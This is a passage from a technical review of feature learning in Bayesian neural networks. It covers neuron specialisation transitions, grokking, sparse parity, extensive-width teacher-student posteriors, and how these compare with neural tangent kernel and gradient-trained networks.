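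They tested the theory on ensembles of 200 sampled networks, starting from N = 700, P = 3,000 and d = 150. For these values, the formula puts the transition at a noise level of κ = 0.18. As the networks became larger, a sharp transition developed around that level, where the cubic part of the output began to approach its target value. The distribution of overlaps also approached the predicted one, with the largest discrepancies near the transition.

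The prior kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, compared with the 3,000 used here. Rubin and colleagues attribute this difference to assisted learning, in which the network learns the direction w* from the easy linear part, and neurons that align with w* can then represent the cubic part too. They say proving a general improvement in sample complexity needs further work. In the later experiments, networks also specialised on a purely cubic target, which has no linear part, so assisted learning can't be the whole explanation.

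### The link to grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers first noticed it on simple mathematical tasks, and they usually plot it against training time. Rubin and colleagues study a version at equilibrium, where accuracy jumps as they change the amount of data, the noise or the width.

The second example is addition modulo a prime number p, a common test case for grokking. The inputs encode two numbers, and the network has a squared activation function. The symmetries of the task reduce the equations to a single unknown, the fraction of the target the network has not yet learned. For N = 1,000 and p = 401, specialised minima begin to matter when the noise variance falls to about 0.227, and the central minimum stops mattering at about 0.175. Between these values, the unlearned fraction falls from nearly 1 to 0.7.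 The specialised neurons have weights that vary as cosines of the input numbers, matching the solutions found in earlier experiments.

These figures come from solving the theory's equations numerically, without sampling any networks. The model also needs an extra penalty on large weights, so its prior is not Gaussian.

The evidence for a link to grokking is suggestive but incomplete. The theory replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error that is part of what defines grokking. Rubin and colleagues do report seeing this difference in finite data sets. The theory also doesn't calculate how long the delay before the jump would be. A barrier between the lazy and specialised states would naturally produce a long delay, but the delay in ordinary training could have a different cause.

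### Sparse parity and input feature selection

Göring and colleagues studied when neurons begin to specialise on a parity task, in which the label is the product of four of the 35 input bits. There are 52,360 ways to choose four bits, so by the bound in the previous section a rotation-invariant kernel needs at least 26,180 examples to reach a learnability of one half. They sampled ReLU networks with 512 neurons and standard scaling, for up to 7.5 million steps each. At low noise, the networks were unaligned with 100 examples and clearly aligned with 1,000. After this transition, only nine of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target, and their weights from the four relevant bits were much larger than those from the other 31.

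To explain this, they first used a mean-field approximation. The alignment then satisfies

A = ω(A) (1 − A)

where ω measures how well the hidden neurons correlate with the target. In the lazy limit, ω does not depend on A, and A = ω/(1 + ω) rises smoothly with the amount of data. If the hidden weights can respond to the remaining error, ω depends on A too, and the resulting feedback can produce an abrupt onset.

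Göring and colleagues place the onset where the unaligned solution becomes unstable. This differs from a first-order transition, in which the lazy state remains a local minimum while another minimum becomes equally deep. Göring and colleagues average the squared error over the data set, so their noise variance corresponds to κ/P here. In the limit of unlimited data and strong regularisation, their formula for a parity of k bits still gives the √(Nd) rule when k is fixed, since it puts the onset where P/κ is proportional to √(Ndk).

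The approximation predicts roughly when learning begins, but after that the test error of the sampled networks drops quickly, while the predicted error declines slowly. Göring and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call input feature selection. All the neurons are updated using the same errors, but a neuron that happens to align slightly better with the relevant bits receives larger updates and aligns further. As it improves the output, the shared errors shrink, and weight decay dominates in the less aligned neurons. They argue that averaging over the other neurons suppresses this competition because it gives every neuron the same distribution.

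Neurons can share a distribution and still specialise. The mixtures in the grokking paper, for example, describe independent neurons that share a distribution with several peaks. A more likely problem is that nine neurons are too few to average over. Each contributes a substantial part of the output, so replacing the others with a smooth average is a poor approximation.

The repair that Göring and colleagues propose is automatic relevance determination, the device Neal uses to give each input coordinate its own variance. They make the prior precision ρⱼ, the inverse of the variance of the weights from coordinate j, adjustable:

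ρⱼ = (α₀ + N/2) / (α₀/d + (N/2)⟨wⱼ²⟩)

where ⟨wⱼ²⟩ is the mean square of those weights and α₀ is a constant, set to 4. At the prior value ⟨wⱼ²⟩ = 1/35, the precision is 35. If the mean square rises to 0.1, the precision falls to about 10, so further growth along that coordinate becomes much cheaper. For an irrelevant coordinate, the weights shrink and the precision rises. This feedback produces the concentrated weights that the simpler theory lacks.

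With this change, the theory closely matches the sampled test errors over a range of noise levels and data sizes. It also reproduces a region where moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed. Göring and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, the noise variance at which learning begins scales as 1/√(dk) in the simpler theory and as 1/√k in the repaired one. The proof assumes that the relevant coordinates have a small head start that does not shrink as d grows. All the parity experiments used d = 35, so they don't test whether the dependence on d disappears in sampled networks.

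The repaired theory uses a different prior from the experiments, which fixed the variances. Its success shows that adjustable variances can imitate the interactions between neurons, at least for targets that depend on a few input coordinates. The second test, on a polynomial of one direction in 18 dimensions, has the same limitation, because that direction involved only two coordinates. Rotating the direction to involve all 18 would make no difference to the sampled networks, since the Gaussian inputs and Gaussian prior are unchanged by rotation, but it would remove most of the benefit of a separate variance for each coordinate. Göring and colleagues accept that their method may suit sparse targets best, and testing it on a rotated target would show directly how much its success depends on sparsity.

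## As many examples as weights: sharp transitions in the optimal posterior

In the previous section, neurons specialised to targets with very few relevant directions. A target can also have as many relevant directions as the network has neurons. Barbier and colleagues study this case in the limit where N is proportional to d and P to d², with a student network that learns from a random teacher of the same shape. When P grows only in proportion to d, such networks reduce to linear models. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory from one hidden layer to several.

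The student's posterior mean is the best possible predictor here, because the student knows the noise level and the distribution of the teacher's weights. For the same reason, the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from another sample from the posterior. The mean squared difference between two independent samples is twice the variance, while the mean squared difference between a sample and the posterior mean is just the variance. A single sampled network therefore has exactly twice the error of the posterior mean, so simulations can estimate the optimal error by drawing one sample per data set and halving its error.

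### What the student can learn without finding the neurons

Write the teacher as

f*(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ*·x), with Σᵢ vᵢ² = 1

where the inputs are standard Gaussian and each wᵢ* has length about 1. Split the activation φ into a linear part, a quadratic part and a remainder, all uncorrelated with each other. (A constant part doesn't matter here.) The linear part of the teacher depends only on the vector Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ*, which has d entries. The quadratic part depends on the matrix M = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ*wᵢ*ᵀ, with about d²/2 distinct entries, and the cubic part already involves about d³/6 numbers.

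With P of order d², the student can learn the linear part almost perfectly and some of the quadratic part, but it has far too few examples to learn the cubic coefficients one by one. However, all the coefficients come from the same Nd weights, so a student that finds the individual vectors wᵢ* learns all the remaining parts at once. Until then, the unlearned parts act like additional label noise.

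How much this matters depends on the activation. For φ(z) = tanh(2z), the linear part makes up 84% of the teacher's variance, the quadratic part 0%, and the remainder 16%. For ReLU with readout weights that average to zero, the shares are 73%, 23% and 3%.

M does not determine the individual neurons. If the readout weights are all equal, M is proportional to W*ᵀW*, where W* has the vectors wᵢ* as its rows, and any rotation that mixes the rows leaves M unchanged. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) traces the student's behaviour at small P to this symmetry. Barbier and colleagues call this small-P regime the universal phase, because the error doesn't depend on whether the teacher's hidden weights are Gaussian or random signs. The student's weights adapt to M in this phase, but no student neuron matches a particular teacher neuron.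 A fixed kernel can also learn a quadratic approximation from order d² examples, so the clearer advantage of feature learning comes with specialisation.

Two kinds of order parameter, the summary quantities that determine the error, describe this. One, R, measures how well the student's version of M aligns with the teacher's. The others are the overlaps qᵢ = wᵢ·wᵢ* between matched neurons, which the theory averages over all neurons with the same readout weight. The optimal error, not counting label noise, is

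ε = (μ₂²/2)(R₀ − R) + Σᵢ vᵢ² [h(1) − h(qᵢ)]

Here μ₂ is the strength of the quadratic part of φ, and R₀ is the value of R at perfect alignment. The function h(q) is the average product of the remainder's values at two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation q. Its expansion starts at q³, so the chance overlaps of order 1/√d between unrelated neurons contribute almost nothing.

### Where the posterior switches

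The simplest case has no quadratic part, Gaussian hidden weights and equal readout weights. All overlaps then have the same value q, and the theory of Barbier and colleagues reduces to maximising

F(q) = −(P/(Nd)) ln[κ + h(1) − h(q)] + q + ln(1 − q)

The first term increases as the fit improves, and the other two penalise agreement with one particular set of weights. The difference in log posterior weight between two maxima is Nd/2 times their difference in F.

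For the purely cubic activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, h(q) = q³. With noise κ = 0.02, the maximum at q = 0 is higher until there are about 1.11 examples per weight. The best overlap then jumps from 0 to 0.94, and the error drops from 1 to 0.18. At N = 100 and d = 200, the jump occurs at about 22,000 examples. With 24,000, the specialised state has about e^1,700 times the posterior probability of the unspecialised one. Doubling the width of both networks doubles the required number of examples, so a fixed data set eventually becomes too small for specialisation as width grows, consistent with the infinite-width theorems.

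The transition depends on the activation. With tanh, the error stays at the level of the best linear fit until the transition and then falls abruptly. With ReLU, the error also declines before the transition, as the student learns M. With a purely quadratic activation and Gaussian hidden weights, the student never specialises, however much data it has, because the rotation symmetry is exact. If the hidden weights are random signs instead, the prior breaks the symmetry, and the theory predicts a transition.

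The readout weights determine how many transitions there are. If they are equal, nearly all neurons specialise together. If they take two different absolute values, the neurons with the larger value specialise first. Gaussian readout weights produce a continuous succession of transitions. Uneven readout weights also make the first transition occur with fewer examples, since the strongest neurons are easier to detect.

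Barbier and colleagues tested these predictions on networks with d = 200 and N = 100 using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses gradients to make long moves. When they started it near the teacher's weights, the errors and overlaps closely followed the specialised solution. They also replaced the Gaussian inputs with shrunken MNIST images but kept a random teacher. The theory, adjusted for correlations between pixels, still worked except at small P. This supports the theory's treatment of the inputs but doesn't show that real labels resemble those of a random network.

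### What depth adds

With two hidden layers and a tanh activation, the layer nearest the input specialises first. The linear part of the second activation passes some of the first layer's signal straight to the output, so the student can identify first-layer neurons before it learns the second layer. In the theory, the second layer's overlap can be non-zero only if the first layer's is. For Gaussian readout weights and two layers of width d/2, the second layer starts to specialise at about P = 2.8d². The theory needs a separate order parameter for the product of the two weight matrices, because the student can partly learn the product without recovering either factor.

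Depth also makes the target harder to learn. With the same number of examples per hidden layer, the optimal error is higher for a teacher with two hidden layers than for a teacher with one. For three or more layers, Barbier and colleagues solve only the case where the activation has neither a linear nor a quadratic part. In that case, no layer's signal can bypass the others, and all the layers specialise at the same point.

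### A staircase of features

Suppose that the teacher's readout weights have a wide range of sizes, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_N. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, follow each neuron, or feature, separately. They isolate teacher neuron i and treat the student's remaining uncertainty about all the others as Gaussian noise, whose variance is the optimal error ε. The student then faces a one-neuron problem with total noise κ + ε, and it recovers the feature when

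(P/d) vᵢ² / (κ + ε) > Λ

where the threshold Λ depends only on the activation. They require P to be much larger than d, but it need not be proportional to d². The activation must have no quadratic part.

The overlap qᵢ maximises s·h(q) + q + ln(1 − q), where s is the left-hand side of the condition. Near q = 0, the gain s·h(q) grows as q³ while the penalty −q − ln(1 − q) grows as q², so a small overlap is always worse than none and the optimal overlap must jump from zero. For the cubic activation, Λ is 1.46 and the overlap jumps to about 0.64. As P grows, the features cross the threshold in order of strength, and each crossing lowers ε a little, which brings the next feature closer to the threshold.

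Equal readout weights are a special case, because each feature can be recovered only once the others stop acting as noise. In the cubic example with κ = 0.02, the condition with ε = 1 gives a threshold of 1.49 examples per weight, but the state in which all the features are recovered has more posterior probability from 1.11 onwards. Both states can satisfy the equations, so Nguyen and Barbier propose choosing between them with a generalisation of F, which they describe as an educated guess outside the cases that the earlier theory covers.

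Their comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used tanh(2z), d = 200 and N = 100. The sampled overlaps and errors agreed well with the theory for several kinds of readout weights, including power laws and exponential decay. But the sampler started with the predicted number of recovered neurons already set to the teacher's values and the rest random. The experiment therefore tests how accurately the student matches the features it recovers, but not how many it should recover.

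Each recovered feature leaves an error of order d/P, and each unrecovered one an error of order vᵢ². If vᵢ is proportional to i^(−β) with β > 1/2, the number of recovered features grows as (P/d)^(1/(2β)), and the error falls as

ε ∝ P^(1/(2β) − 1)

For β = 1, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of features the student recovers and halves the error. Once P passes the order of N^(2β)d, the student has recovered all the features, and the error falls as 1/P. With β = 1, N = 100 and d = 200, this happens at around two million examples, up to a constant factor.

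In the regime where P is proportional to d², the readout weights also decide whether the specialised neurons are a sizeable part of the layer:

| Teacher's readout weights | Recovered features | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in size, above the transition | proportional to d | order 1 |
| Power law, β > 1/2 | d^(1/(2β)) | d^(1/(2β) − 1) |
| Exponential decay | ln d | (ln d)/d |
| Only a few non-zero | constant | 1/d |

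A second hidden layer removes much of this variety. For activations with neither a linear nor a quadratic part, Nguyen and Barbier find that the student learns nothing until P reaches the order of N₁d, where N₁ is the width of the first layer. The first layer and the strongest second-layer features then appear together. With much more data, the error falls as N₁d/P regardless of the readout weights, because the error from estimating the first layer dominates.

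### Proofs and heuristics

Little of this has been proven. Many of the calculations assume the student knows the readout weights. When those weights are discrete, this assumption provably makes no difference to leading order, because learning them involves at most order N units of information, compared with order d² for the hidden weights. Nguyen and Barbier also prove that the squared overlap between different neurons averages at most order 1/N when the readout weights are equal, and they assume the same when the weights are unequal.

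The formulas for the posterior come from the replica method, and the staircase comes from the related cavity method, which removes one component and calculates how the rest respond. Both derivations assume that certain sums are Gaussian and that the overlaps settle to fixed values. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their result for one hidden layer is exact when the activation has no quadratic part, and they have a partial proof. They are equally confident about deep networks whose activation has no linear or quadratic part.

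The results for ReLU are less certain because its quadratic part forces Barbier and colleagues to replace the distribution of M with a simpler one that has the same second moment. Other researchers have a rigorous result for purely quadratic activations with Gaussian weights, where no specialisation can occur. For widths up to about d, the replica equations nevertheless seem to select a specialised solution. The predicted log-probability is off by at most about 1%, and Barbier and colleagues can't rule out numerical error as the cause.

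### Reaching the specialised state

As in the previous section, a barrier can keep a sampler in the unspecialised state. In the cubic example, q = 0 remains a local maximum of F at any number of examples per weight.

Barbier and colleagues saw this when they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from random weights on ReLU networks with P = 3d² and tanh networks with P = 2.5d², both with discrete readout weights. The error quickly fell to its value in the universal phase and plateaued. It eventually fell further, but the time this took grew exponentially with d. With random-sign hidden weights, a Metropolis–Hastings sampler specialised only when it started from the teacher's weights.

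Other algorithms stop at a similar point. Barbier and colleagues adapted a fast method that combines message passing with an estimate of M. Its error matches the universal error at every P because the method cannot, by construction, find individual neurons. The optimiser ADAM, applied to ReLU networks with equal teacher readouts, stalled at twice the universal error, the error expected of a single sample from the unspecialised state. A student five times as wide as the teacher reached about 1.2 times the universal error, as an average of five such samples would. The extra width reduced variance without producing specialisation. For Gaussian readout weights, the experiments were inconclusive and gave no clear sign of difficulty.

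Failures of particular algorithms don't prove that the problem is hard. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, provide more general evidence of hardness, though in a different limit, where d goes to infinity before N becomes large. In this limit, specialisation is statistically possible with order Nd examples. To find out how many examples an efficient algorithm needs, they analyse approximate message passing, which is optimal among first-order iterative methods. The number depends on the smallest power b for which φ(z)^b correlates with z² − 1. Any activation with a quadratic part has b = 1, and most others have b = 2.

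For even activations, Defilippis and colleagues prove that message passing needs on the order of N^b·d examples. With b = 2 and N = 100, that is about a hundred times more than the posterior needs, up to constants. The neurons that the algorithm has not yet identified act as noise and hide the others. When b = 1, the number of examples needed by message passing grows at the same rate as the number needed by the posterior. ReLU has b = 1, yet the samplers for ReLU networks stalled at six examples per weight. Efficient algorithms may need a larger constant multiple of Nd, or the order in which the limits are taken may matter.

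More data can also make the specialised state reachable in polynomial time. Zhou and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step, for teachers and students with equal, fixed readout weights. The student first learns the linear part and then the quadratic part. The overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron then grows at a rate proportional to its (r − 1)th power, where r is the degree of the first component of φ above the quadratic. Even the largest overlap starts at only about √(ln N/N), so growth is very slow at first.

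Zhou and colleagues estimate that specialisation takes about N^r steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the learning rate is small enough to control the noise in the gradients. That is N³ for tanh (r = 3) and N⁴ for ReLU (r = 4), whereas the posterior specialises at order N² examples. In networks with up to 560 neurons and inputs, trained at a fixed learning rate of 0.1, specialisation began sooner, after about N^(1 + r/2) steps, again ignoring logarithmic factors. They attribute the difference to the linear and quadratic parts, which stop adding noise to the gradients once the student has learned them. The number of examples needed still grows as N^2.5 for tanh and N³ for ReLU.

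## What gradient-trained networks show, and how far it carries over

Most of the evidence that neural networks learn features comes from networks trained by gradient descent, and it applies to Bayesian networks only to the extent that the two behave alike. In the theory of each, networks have a lazy limit at infinite width, and a smaller readout scale restores feature learning. But the two lazy limits have different kernels.

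### The neural tangent kernel

When gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the error at an input x′, the output at another input x changes as well. The neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how strongly:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ [∂f(x)/∂θ] [∂f(x′)/∂θ]

The sum runs over all trainable weights θ. Take the two-layer network with standard scaling, and write each input weight as a standard normal variable divided by √d, so that all the trainable numbers start at a similar size. Then

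Θ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + (x·x′/d) (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·x′)

The first term comes from the readout weights and is the hidden-layer kernel. The second comes from the hidden weights. As N grows, Θ converges to a fixed function and stays there during training, because each weight moves very little. Training on squared error in small steps then ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x)ᵀ Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀)

where f₀(x) is the initial output at x, f₀ lists the initial outputs on the training inputs, and Θ(x) lists the kernel values between x and those inputs.

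If only the readout weights learn, K replaces Θ in this formula. The initial function is a random draw from the Gaussian process prior with covariance K, and the correction turns it into an exact draw from the noiseless posterior. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) notes this agreement and that the two kernels generally differ once other layers learn too. An ensemble of infinitely wide networks therefore samples the lazy Bayesian posterior when only the readouts are trained, but not when all layers are.

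The two kernels' predictions can differ sizeably. With ReLU neurons and one training example with label y, if a new input has cosine similarity 0.5 to the example, the prior kernel predicts 0.61y on average and the tangent kernel predicts 0.47y.

In the tangent-kernel limit, gradient descent trains both layers. In the one-example network with N = 1,000 and y = 3, it changes each readout weight by about 0.047wᵢ and each hidden weight by about 0.047aᵢ, so the two layers contribute about equally to the change in output. Training the readout alone requires changing each readout weight by 0.095wᵢ. The forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* describes the tangent-kernel limit as one where only the last layer's weights change noticeably, but that description fits the Bayesian limit better.

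### Initialisation, weight decay and noise

In the one-example network, gradient training and the posterior also lead to different values of k under mean-field scaling. Small gradient steps change aᵢ in proportion to wᵢ and wᵢ in proportion to aᵢ, which keeps k² − m² constant, where m is the average of aᵢwᵢ. Training that starts from standard normal weights and an output of zero therefore ends at k² = 1 + m², where m is y/√N under standard scaling and y under mean-field scaling. The mean-field result is then k² = 1 + y², whereas the posterior's equation was k² = k + y².

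The table gives the final kernel k for y = 3 and N = 1,000, leaving out random differences between networks. In the last column, the initial weights have variance 4, while the prior still has variance 1.

| Procedure | Standard scaling | Mean-field scaling | Mean-field, larger initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the readout only | 1.000 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Gradient descent on all weights | 1.005 | 3.16 | 5.00 |
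| The same with very weak weight decay, run to the end | 0.095 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Langevin sampling with very little noise | 1.008 | 3.54 | 3.54 |

The result of gradient descent without weight decay depends on the initial weights, but Langevin sampling loses this dependence, and the prior takes over the role of the initialisation. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same point for infinitely wide networks: after long noisy training, the training parameters determine the weight variances in the kernel, whereas the tangent-kernel solution keeps a term that depends on the initial weights. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (2023) writes both procedures as one equation, in which they differ only by the noise and a penalty on the squared weights.

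The third row shows that the injected noise is needed to keep the weights at the size the prior sets. Weight decay alone shrinks them to the smallest values that fit the label, which under standard scaling reduces the kernel to a tenth of its initial value. This helps explain why Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found, in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, that weight decay can break the match between trained networks and kernel methods even at large widths. They also point out that weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while adding a ridge to the tangent kernel amounts to pulling them towards their initial values.

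Training time matters for the same reason. If the data do not constrain a weight, Langevin sampling with unit prior variance erases its starting value at a rate ηκ per step, where η is the step size and κ is the noise variance. With η = 0.001 and κ = 0.01, this takes on the order of 100,000 steps. The tangent-kernel limit keeps the training time fixed, so training never lasts long enough for this to happen.

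### Which combinations of scale and learning rate learn features

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classify the infinite-width limits of ordinary training. They scale the size of each layer's initial weights, a fixed multiplier for each layer and the learning rate as powers of the width. Some choices of these powers make training unstable, and others leave the function unchanged. They prove that every remaining choice either learns features or reduces to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof covers networks that use tanh or a smooth version of ReLU and train for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width.

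Applied to the two-layer network with readout exponent g, their conditions allow a learning rate of at most order N^(2g−1) for g between 1/2 and 1. At that rate, the activation of a typical neuron changes by

N^(−(1−g))

which vanishes as N grows unless g = 1. Above g = 1, no learning rate works: one large enough to change the output also makes the activations blow up.

The Bayesian calculation follows the same pattern. To keep the ridge λ fixed, the noise variance must scale as N^(1−2g), the inverse of how the learning rate scales. The misfit term then grows as N^(2g−1) and the rarity term as N, so they balance when the kernel changes by an amount of order N^(−2(1−g)).

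| Readout exponent g | Learning rate | Change in activations | Bayesian noise variance | Change in posterior kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | constant | N^(−1/2) | constant | 1/N |
| 3/4 | N^(1/2) | N^(−1/4) | N^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) |
| 1 | N | constant | 1/N | constant |

For a fixed data set, both theories therefore place the boundary at g = 1.

Yang and Hu extend the g = 1 case to deep networks with their maximal-update parametrisation. It makes the initial readout weights smaller, of order 1/N instead of 1/√N, and sets each layer's effective learning rate so that every weight matrix changes the activations as much as stability permits. They computed the infinite-width limit for word embeddings and few-shot recognition of handwritten characters, two tasks that depend on learned features. This limit outperformed both the tangent kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached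 it as they grew wider.

They call their feature-learning limits "incompatible with any Bayesian perspective" because the function becomes deterministic and starts at zero. That is true if one first finds a limiting prior over functions and then conditions it on data, as is usual, since under mean-field scaling that prior contains only the zero function. Papagiannouli and colleagues instead condition at finite width, with noise that shrinks as 1/N, and then take the width to infinity. Their posterior also becomes deterministic, but it does learn features.

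Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, uses a three-layer linear network to show that once training is stable and every layer contributes, the only remaining choice is how far the hidden activations move. Large movements require small initial outputs. At finite width, the behaviour changes smoothly with this choice, and a sharp boundary between the regimes appears only in the infinite-width limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, describe gradient descent with equations like those of Lauditi and colleagues, in which single neurons and kernels determine each other. Bordelon and Pehlevan's feature-learning strength plays the same role as r in the Bayesian theory, and setting it to zero recovers the tangent kernel. Because their theory follows the training path, its kernels must compare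 activations at every pair of times. With 300 examples and 100 time points, the matrices have 30,000 rows, compared with 300 for the posterior.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say it is now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

### Large learning rates under standard scaling

Most practitioners draw the readout weights with variance of order 1/N, instead of using a small readout scale, and train all layers at a single learning rate. Each readout weight then changes by roughly the learning rate times a neuron's activation, and N such changes add up in the output. A learning rate above order 1/N therefore makes the outputs grow without bound as the network widens, while one of order 1/N gives lazy training. Yet the learning rates that work best in practice shrink much more slowly with width, often roughly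 as 1/√N.

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), Haas, Bordt and colleagues trace this to the loss function. With squared error, a large output produces a large gradient, which makes the next output larger. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient depends on the predicted probabilities and can't exceed a fixed size. The outputs can then diverge while the loss, gradients and activations remain stable. Haas and colleagues prove that this happens in networks with at least two hidden layers, at learning rates from just above order 1/N up to order 1/√N. At the upper end, the hidden layers keep learning features no matter how wide the network is.

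They first tested two other explanations. One was that weight updates become less aligned with the activations over long training, which would make large steps less dangerous. In transformers, alignment did fall during training, but after about 2,000 batches it still depended only weakly on width. The other was that a large learning rate causes an early spike in the loss, after which training settles in a flatter region. They showed that in a two-layer linear network this mechanism still requires a learning rate of order 1/N. Experiments with fully connected networks and GPT-style language models were consistent with the explanation based on the loss.

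A posterior has no learning rate, so it has no equivalent of this route. It also wouldn't favour the large outputs that this route produces. With 10,000 neurons and a learning rate of order 1/√N, the outputs grow to order 100. For one example with K₀ = 1, raising the output from 5 to 100 improves the log likelihood of the correct class by less than 0.01 but, with a frozen hidden layer, lowers the log prior probability by about 5,000. Feature learning in a network trained this way is therefore weak evidence that the same network's posterior would learn features.

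### Trained networks against their kernels

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, located the boundary experimentally. They subtracted the initial function from the network's output and multiplied the result by a constant α, so that α = 1 corresponds to standard scaling and α = 1/√N to mean-field scaling. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude in networks with three hidden layers, trained to sort 10,000 images of clothing into two groups. For each setting they trained 10 to 20 networks without weight decay or injected noise.

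The test-error curves for different widths coincided when plotted against α√N, as the theory predicts. The error matched that of a frozen tangent kernel once α√N reached about 1,000. At α = 1, this would take about a million neurons per layer, so a network of ordinary width is not fully lazy on this task even with standard scaling.

Learning features helped convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but fully connected networks generally had lower test errors in the lazy regime. In both regimes, the random differences between trained networks shrank as 1/√N, and averaging several networks of moderate width gave about the same improvement as making one network wider.

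Lee and colleagues compared finite networks with the kernels of infinite ones on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Their standard fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and their convolutional network had eight layers of 512 channels. The kernels beat the fully connected network, even after the researchers added large learning rates, weight decay and early stopping to its training. An ensemble of fully connected networks matched the kernels, which suggests that the single network's main problem was variance. Convolutional networks that average their features over the whole image outperformed the corresponding kernels, and ensembles of them outperformed every kernel tested.

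In convolutional networks without this averaging, the kernel was more accurate at first, but combining weight decay with early stopping raised the network's accuracy by 10–15% and put it ahead. Large learning rates raised accuracy by a percent or two in most architectures and by about 5% in one. The outcome therefore depended heavily on architecture and training, and the experiments provide no evidence that learned features improved accuracy in fully connected networks.

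Lee and colleagues also found that the prior kernel usually predicts better than the tangent kernel, provided the ridge is tuned for each. This is surprising because the prior kernel can be seen as a network with only its last layer trained, so in the lazy regime, also training the hidden weights usually made the predictions worse.

### Whether lazy networks have features after all

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue that it goes too far to call lazy networks featureless. Each neuron's activation barely changes, but there are so many neurons that the change in the layer as a whole need not vanish. They prove that the inner product of two inputs' last-layer activations changes during training, even at infinite width.

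The inner product is a sum over neurons, whereas K is an average. In the one-example network with standard scaling, gradient descent raises Σᵢ wᵢ² by about y²/2 at every width, or 4.5 for y = 3, which raises k by 4.5/N. Which measure matters depends on how the hidden layer will be used.

One common use is transfer learning, where someone discards the readout and trains a new one for another task. The new readout depends on the hidden layer through K, so a change of order 1/N in each entry is useless for a small data set. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining in the tangent-kernel limit gives no advantage over random initialisation, even if the whole network is then trained further. The finding that the prior kernel usually outperforms the tangent kernel also suggests that the collective change has little value for the original task. (If the second task has about as many examples as the network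 has neurons, many small changes in the same direction can add up, as they do in the proportional limit.)

The experiment by St-Arnaud and colleagues is hard to interpret as evidence about lazy networks. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text, with each word represented by its own input coordinate. The last layer's activations moved by a total distance of 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000, or 0.049 and 0.061 per neuron after dividing by the square root of the width. In a lazy network, the total would stay about the same and the change per neuron would fall by a factor of 1.7. The increase suggests either that these networks were not following the lazy limit or that training went further at the larger width.

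They also argue that Yang and Hu's word-embedding test was unfair to the tangent kernel because it used a linear network with one hidden layer, where different words have unrelated random features. Adding a second, nonlinear layer correlates the features of different words. But every pair of words starts out equally far apart, so the prior kernel gives every pair the same similarity. These correlations therefore hold no information about meaning, which would still have to come from training.

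### Specialisation during training

With as many examples as weights, we can compare a training path with a posterior for the same teacher. Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) found the same order of events in both, with specialisation last, although training needs more examples to specialise.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why specialisation comes sooner than their estimate for noisy training. The linear and quadratic parts of the teacher still add noise to each step after the student has learned them, but the student quickly corrects errors in those parts, so most of this noise cancels over time. They call this quadratic shielding. If the correction were perfect, a ReLU student could use a learning rate about 75 times larger. They tested the mechanism by tracking how far the overlaps between student and teacher neurons drifted. Over long intervals, the noise depended on the strength of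 the unlearned part as expected from shielding.

The final state can differ from the posterior's too. The nonlinear part of ReLU is the same for z and −z, so during specialisation it is equally useful for a student neuron to point along a teacher neuron or in the opposite direction. The student neuron's initial overlap determines which direction it takes. Since the readout weights are fixed and equal, the student can reproduce the teacher exactly only if all its neurons point the right way. In simulations, ReLU students became stuck with some neurons pointing the right way and others the opposite way. Students with tanh or ELU activations, whose nonlinear parts differ between z and −z, ended up correctly aligned.

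With noiseless labels and enough examples, the posterior would give the mixed states negligible probability because they don't fit the data. Networks end up in them because of the path training took. The time estimates and the comparison also assume that training never reuses an example. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that repeated passes over the same data can help networks learn some features faster.

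### Sampling the posterior of a modern network

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) give the closest approximation to a posterior for a network of practical design. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors, computing every gradient on the whole data set. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. Their main networks were a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network for classifying film reviews.

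Averaging over the posterior gave better predictions than standard training or ensembles of separately trained networks. Artificially sharpening the posterior, which earlier work had found necessary, had almost no benefit. The results also changed little with the scale or shape of the prior over weights, which makes it more reasonable to compare them with theories that assume a Gaussian prior. But posterior averaging did surprisingly badly on corrupted or shifted images.

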